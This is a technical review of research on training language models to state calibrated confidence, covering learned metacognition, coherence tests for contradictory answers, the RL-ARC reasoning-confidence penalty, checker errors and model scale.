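Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open language models to predict their own accuracy and then examined what the predictions tracked. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers subjects from physics to law, from the medical collection MedMCQA, and from a set of arithmetic problems they generated themselves. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic set each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five datasets in total. The models chose an option without writing out any reasoning.

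For each question, they recorded the probability that the model gave each option. They define the model's accuracy on a question as the probability of the correct option. They also measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here M is the number of options and H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ is the entropy of their probabilities πⱼ. Consistency is 0 if every option has the same probability and 1 if one option has probability 1. Accuracy and consistency usually go together in a competent model, but one can be very high while the other is very low, as in this invented example.

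| Question | Probabilities of the four options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | Paris 97%, the others 1% each | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Capital of Australia | Sydney 97%, Canberra and the others 1% each | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| A question the model knows nothing about | 25% each | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Yax and colleagues then trained a copy of each model to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and options alone. Each copy had a small set of added weights and a linear probe on its last layer. The loss was the squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy, so it did not depend on consistency. They held out whole topics for testing. Training on MMLU-Pro excluded computer science, history and philosophy, and training on arithmetic excluded multiplication by a one-digit number.

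Before training, the confidence that the models stated had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. (The untrained models wrote a percentage, while the later figure comes from the probe, so some of the difference may be due to the method.)

On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the trained confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On arithmetic with four options, it correlated more with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). Averaged over the ten models, the correlation with consistency was 0.12 higher than the correlation with accuracy on the MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA sets, and 0.27 lower on the arithmetic sets.

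Yax and colleagues suspected that arithmetic differed because its held-out questions resemble its training questions. One-digit and two-digit multiplication are much more alike than chemistry and philosophy. To check, they tested every trained model on all five datasets. After training on arithmetic, the models' confidence followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA. After training on MMLU-Pro or MedMCQA, it followed consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic, so arithmetic itself does not make accuracy easy to predict.

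They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the training questions, using a separate model that places texts with similar meanings close together. As the distance grew, confidence moved away from accuracy and towards consistency. The correlation between distance and this shift was 0.49, which is a clear trend with many exceptions.

The two abilities also appear at different times. The correlation between confidence and consistency peaks early in training and then stays stable. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, confidence at first follows consistency on both training and test questions. As training continues, it comes to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions but keeps following consistency on the test questions. The early phase is very short on arithmetic.

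The last layer of a model directly determines the option probabilities, so a probe there might pick up consistency only because it is so close to the output. Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The models still followed consistency on MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, by almost the same margin. However, they largely stopped tracking accuracy on arithmetic, and the overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55.

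The use of consistency has been compared to first-person knowledge, and learned success rates to what an outside observer could work out from someone's past results. This comparison explains why more training of the same sort wouldn't necessarily help. A model's success at pharmacology is little evidence of how it will do at ophthalmology.

### Errors the model makes every time

Confidence that follows how consistently the model gives an answer is least useful for errors the model makes every time. In the example above, it would be equally high for Paris and for Sydney. Something similar happened with Qwen3.5-9B on MedMCQA. On many questions where the model gave the right option almost no probability, its trained confidence was far too high, and that confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a random guess.

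A model probably can't avoid this without outside help. Its training text contains false statements, and it may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Asking again doesn't help, because every sampled answer is Sydney. Consistency is still a reasonable guide when most of a model's firm beliefs are true, and it was the more general of the two signals in these experiments.

These models predicted their accuracy before answering, which limits how far the result applies to RLCR. An RLCR model states its confidence last, so it can take into account problems that no model can know about from the question alone, such as a calculation that doesn't add up. Yax and colleagues also used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, and their trained copies could no longer answer questions, so confidence and answers did not develop together as they do in RLCR. They also mostly report correlations,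 which don't show whether confidence is too high or too low on average.

The result is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about RLCR. If the model's sense of how firmly it holds an answer is general, but its estimate of the success rate this implies comes from the training questions, that would explain why ranking held up better than calibration from HotpotQA to other datasets. A test would be to sample many answers from an RLCR model on unfamiliar questions and check whether its stated confidence tracks the share of samples that agree or the share that are right. The written analysis might help with some consistent errors, but the same model writes it, and a model that consistently answers Sydney is unlikely to question that answer.

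### Confidence in contradictory answers

Confidences in mutually exclusive answers should add up to at most 1, so a higher total can reveal overconfidence without a reference answer. Damani and colleagues used this as a coherence test. They sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence for each distinct answer, and added up the averages.

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times. It answers 42 six times, with an average confidence of 70%, 41 three times, with an average of 50%, and 40 once, with 40%. At most one of these answers can be right, so the three confidences should sum to no more than 100%. They sum to 160%, so they are too high by at least 60 percentage points in total.

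On HotpotQA, the sums of the RLCR model's confidence across its different answers to a question clustered tightly around 1. On the other datasets that Damani and colleagues show, the sums exceeded 1 but were much closer to it than the RLVR model's. That comparison is not very demanding, because a model that always states 100% gets a sum equal to the number of different answers it gives, so almost any reduction in confidence brings the sum closer to 1. Damani and colleagues conclude that RLCR models may still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

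The test needs no marking, so a developer could run it on any new kind of question with a single right answer. But like consistency, it misses errors that a model repeats. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" every time with 95% confidence gets a sum of 0.95 and passes.

### A second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee designed RL-ARC to reduce overconfidence on unfamiliar questions. They argue that a model should be less sure of an answer if it doubts the reasoning behind it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the RLCR reward. For a right answer, the penalty is λ₁ · (q − r)², which encourages the answer confidence q to match the reasoning confidence r. For a wrong answer, it is λ₂ · r², which pushes r down.

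After training on mathematics, the models were tested on six sets of other questions, including StrategyQA, which asks yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and NQ-Open, which contains factual questions people had typed into Google. Average ECE was 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.20 for its RLCR version, and 0.17 for Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.22. Both models were also slightly more accurate on these sets than their RLCR versions. A run on HotpotQA gave the same improvement for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.20 to 0.16, and the average for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.28 to 0.19.

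These reductions in measured error are real, but the reward encourages models to understate their confidence somewhat, which lowers ECE wherever a model is overconfident. The size of this effect depends on the two weights.

Take an answer with a chance p of being right. For any stated q, the best r is a compromise between q, which avoids the penalty on right answers, and 0, which avoids the penalty on wrong ones. At that compromise, the expected extra penalty is k · q², where

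k = p(1 − p) · λ₁λ₂ / (pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₂)

The extra penalty grows with q, so it works like a tax on confidence, and the number that earns the most reward becomes

q = p / (1 + k)

With both weights at 1, this formula gives the 40% calculated earlier for a true chance of 50%. The average combined penalty is 0.30 for stating 40% and at least 0.3125 for honestly stating 50%. Lee and Lee use smaller weights, λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 0.15. At these values, the confidence with the lowest average penalty for a true chance of 50% is about 47%, and the understatement is never more than 3 points. The formula alone therefore can't account for the whole improvement of 4 or 5 points, but the results for separate datasets suggest that one of the models did lower its confidence overall.

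### How much of the gain is a general lowering?

In this table, each cell gives the RLCR result first and the RL-ARC result second.

| Test set | Accuracy, Qwen2.5-7B | ECE, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy, Qwen3-8B | ECE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 68%, 74% | 0.09, 0.19 | 72%, 71% | 0.04, 0.03 |
| TriviaQA | 60%, 61% | 0.05, 0.04 | 61%, 60% | 0.18, 0.14 |
| NQ-Open | 49%, 49% | 0.14, 0.09 | 49%, 50% | 0.27, 0.21 |
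| HotpotQA | 47%, 48% | 0.15, 0.06 | 62%, 61% | 0.26, 0.24 |
| GPQA | 40%, 38% | 0.24, 0.17 | 51%, 56% | 0.12, 0.05 |
| SimpleQA | 12%, 13% | 0.51, 0.43 | 11%, 11% | 0.46, 0.35 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, RL-ARC reduced ECE on the five harder sets and doubled it on StrategyQA, the easiest. If the model was either mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident on each set, we can estimate its average confidence from its accuracy and ECE. For RL-ARC, the estimate is 56% on SimpleQA, where the model got 13% right, and 55% on StrategyQA, where it got 74% right. The other sets give similar figures, so the model seems to have stated about the same confidence whatever the questions were.

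Stating 55% for every answer would have given an average ECE of 0.16 and a Brier score of 0.26 on these six sets, the same as RL-ARC. The same estimate for RLCR is 62 to 64% on the four hardest sets, close to the 66% that the RLCR model got right on Big-Math, the collection it trained on. The RLCR model seems to have used roughly its success rate on mathematics as its confidence in other subjects, and RL-ARC seems to have lowered that confidence by several points. The average AUROC was 0.54 for both methods, compared with 0.53 before training.

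The HotpotQA run shows a similar pattern. ECE fell on the four datasets where Qwen2.5-7B was least accurate and rose on the two where it was most accurate. It went from 0.05 to 0.07 on TriviaQA and from 0.08 to 0.15 on GSM8K.

Lee and Lee tried to rule out this objection by randomly shuffling the RL-ARC model's confidences among its answers, which keeps the overall distribution but breaks the link between each confidence and its answer. Average ECE on the six sets rose from 0.16 to 0.19, so they conclude that a flatter distribution can't explain the whole gain. The control shows that RL-ARC's confidences contain some information about individual answers, but RLCR's do too. Shuffling also adds errors that a uniform lowering would not, because it moves very high and very low confidences to answers they don't belong to. A better control would subtract the same amount from every RLCR confidence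 and measure how much of the improvement remains.

Their ablation also suggests that the improvement comes from lower confidence. Average ECE was 0.15 with only the penalty on wrong answers, slightly better than with both terms, and 0.21 with only the penalty for disagreement on right answers, no better than RLCR. With the penalty on wrong answers alone, the best reasoning confidence is always 0, so it contains no information about the reasoning. The best answer confidence is then exactly p, so the formula doesn't explain why answer confidence would fall. Perhaps a model that learns to write a low reasoning confidence also tends to write a lower answer confidence beside it.

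The gain also depends on the weights. Across the six pairs of weights that Lee and Lee report, average ECE ranged from 0.16 to 0.20, and their default pair tied for the lowest.

The evidence for Qwen3-8B is more favourable to the method. AUROC rose on all six sets, by 0.01 to 0.05, and its average rose from 0.66 to 0.69. Subtracting a constant from every confidence could not have raised it. The model's confidence also varied with the questions, averaging at most 46% on SimpleQA and at least 68% on StrategyQA. Stating 55% every time would have given a lower ECE, 0.13, but a worse Brier score, 0.25 against 0.23, and a developer could choose 55% only by knowing the test results. Some of the improvement therefore comes from judging individual answers better, although the large drop on SimpleQA must come mainly from lower confidence, because accuracy there stayed at 11%.

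Qwen3-8B also started with a better AUROC on these sets, 0.65 before any training, and RLCR raised it only to 0.66. With both models, RLCR training on mathematics mostly changed how high the confidence was outside mathematics and did little to help it rank correct answers above wrong ones. In contrast, Damani and colleagues' Qwen2.5-7B run on HotpotQA raised AUROC on other datasets from 0.54 to 0.68. Training on HotpotQA with missing paragraphs may teach doubt that carries over to other subjects better than training on mathematics does, though Lee and Lee's HotpotQA run reached only 0.57 on a slightly different mix of tests.

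### Checkers that mark wrongly

All of these methods treat the checker's verdict as the truth. Suppose that a checker rejects a share a of right answers and accepts a share b of wrong ones, at random. The best confidence to state, the chance that the checker accepts the answer, is then

q = (1 − a) · p + b · (1 − p)

If a is 10% and b is 5%, a model certain to be right should state 90%, and one certain to be wrong should state 5%. Random errors like these narrow the range of stated confidence but don't change its ranking. A developer who knows both rates can undo the effect by solving for p.

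Systematic errors in the checker are more serious than random ones. If a checker regularly accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, reinforcement learning will make that kind of answer more common, and the calibration reward will teach the model to be confident in it. The usual calibration measures wouldn't detect this if the same checker grades the test.

Damani and colleagues avoided most checker errors in mathematics by training only on problems with numerical answers, but a developer who wants calibrated confidence on proofs or derivations can't restrict training this way.

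The tests on unfamiliar questions also changed how answers were marked. For TriviaQA, SimpleQA, CommonsenseQA and GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged whether the model's final answer agreed with the reference, whereas HotpotQA training required an exact match. A model trained under strict marking should be underconfident under lenient marking, so the change may account for some of the calibration error outside HotpotQA. It can't explain the overconfidence on SimpleQA.

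### Answers that nobody can check

Many requests, such as summarizing a contract or advising on a difficult decision, have no answer that a program can mark, so the calibration reward can't be computed for them. Often it's also unclear what the confidence would refer to, because an essay can be right in some places and wrong in others.

One option is to train on questions with checkable answers and hope that the confidence carries over to questions without them. The experiments above suggest that the transfer is only partial even when the new questions also have short, definite answers. The model's confidence still ranks its answers by likely correctness to some degree, but the numbers reflect the training questions, and the training gives little protection against firm false beliefs. Yax and colleagues name open-ended text and reasoning tasks as their next step.

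Another option is to break a long response into separate claims and ask the model for its confidence in each. A person could then check a sample of the claims and compare the results with the stated confidences. This would take a person's time, but it would at least measure calibration on the real task. The coherence test of Damani and colleagues could supplement these checks where claims contradict each other, though someone would still have to decide which claims are incompatible.

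RL-ARC is relevant to this problem because nobody grades the reasoning during training. After training, Lee and Lee had a language model judge whether each piece of reasoning supported the correct answer. By that measure, RL-ARC improved the calibration of the reasoning confidence more than RLCR did and produced fewer correct answers with wrong or irrelevant reasoning. They caution that such a judge can make mistakes, so a developer would need to check it before trusting the result.

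### Larger models

The models in these experiments are small. Yax and colleagues used ten models and give their range as 3 to 9 billion parameters, although one of them, phi-4, has 14 billion. They compressed all ten to 4-bit precision to fit on a single processor. Damani and colleagues trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, as did Lee and Lee.

The best comparison across model sizes comes from Ma and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with RLCR. The two models had almost the same ECE on mathematics. However, the range of sizes is narrow, less than a doubling, and both tests were on the subject the models were trained on.

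Either outcome is plausible for much larger models. As a model becomes more competent, its consistent answers are more often right, so consistency becomes a better guide to accuracy. But if extra knowledge mainly removes the errors that vary between samples, more of the remaining errors will be ones the model makes consistently, which neither repeated sampling nor the coherence test can catch. A developer could find out which effect is stronger by counting how many of the wrong answers appear in every sample as model size increases.
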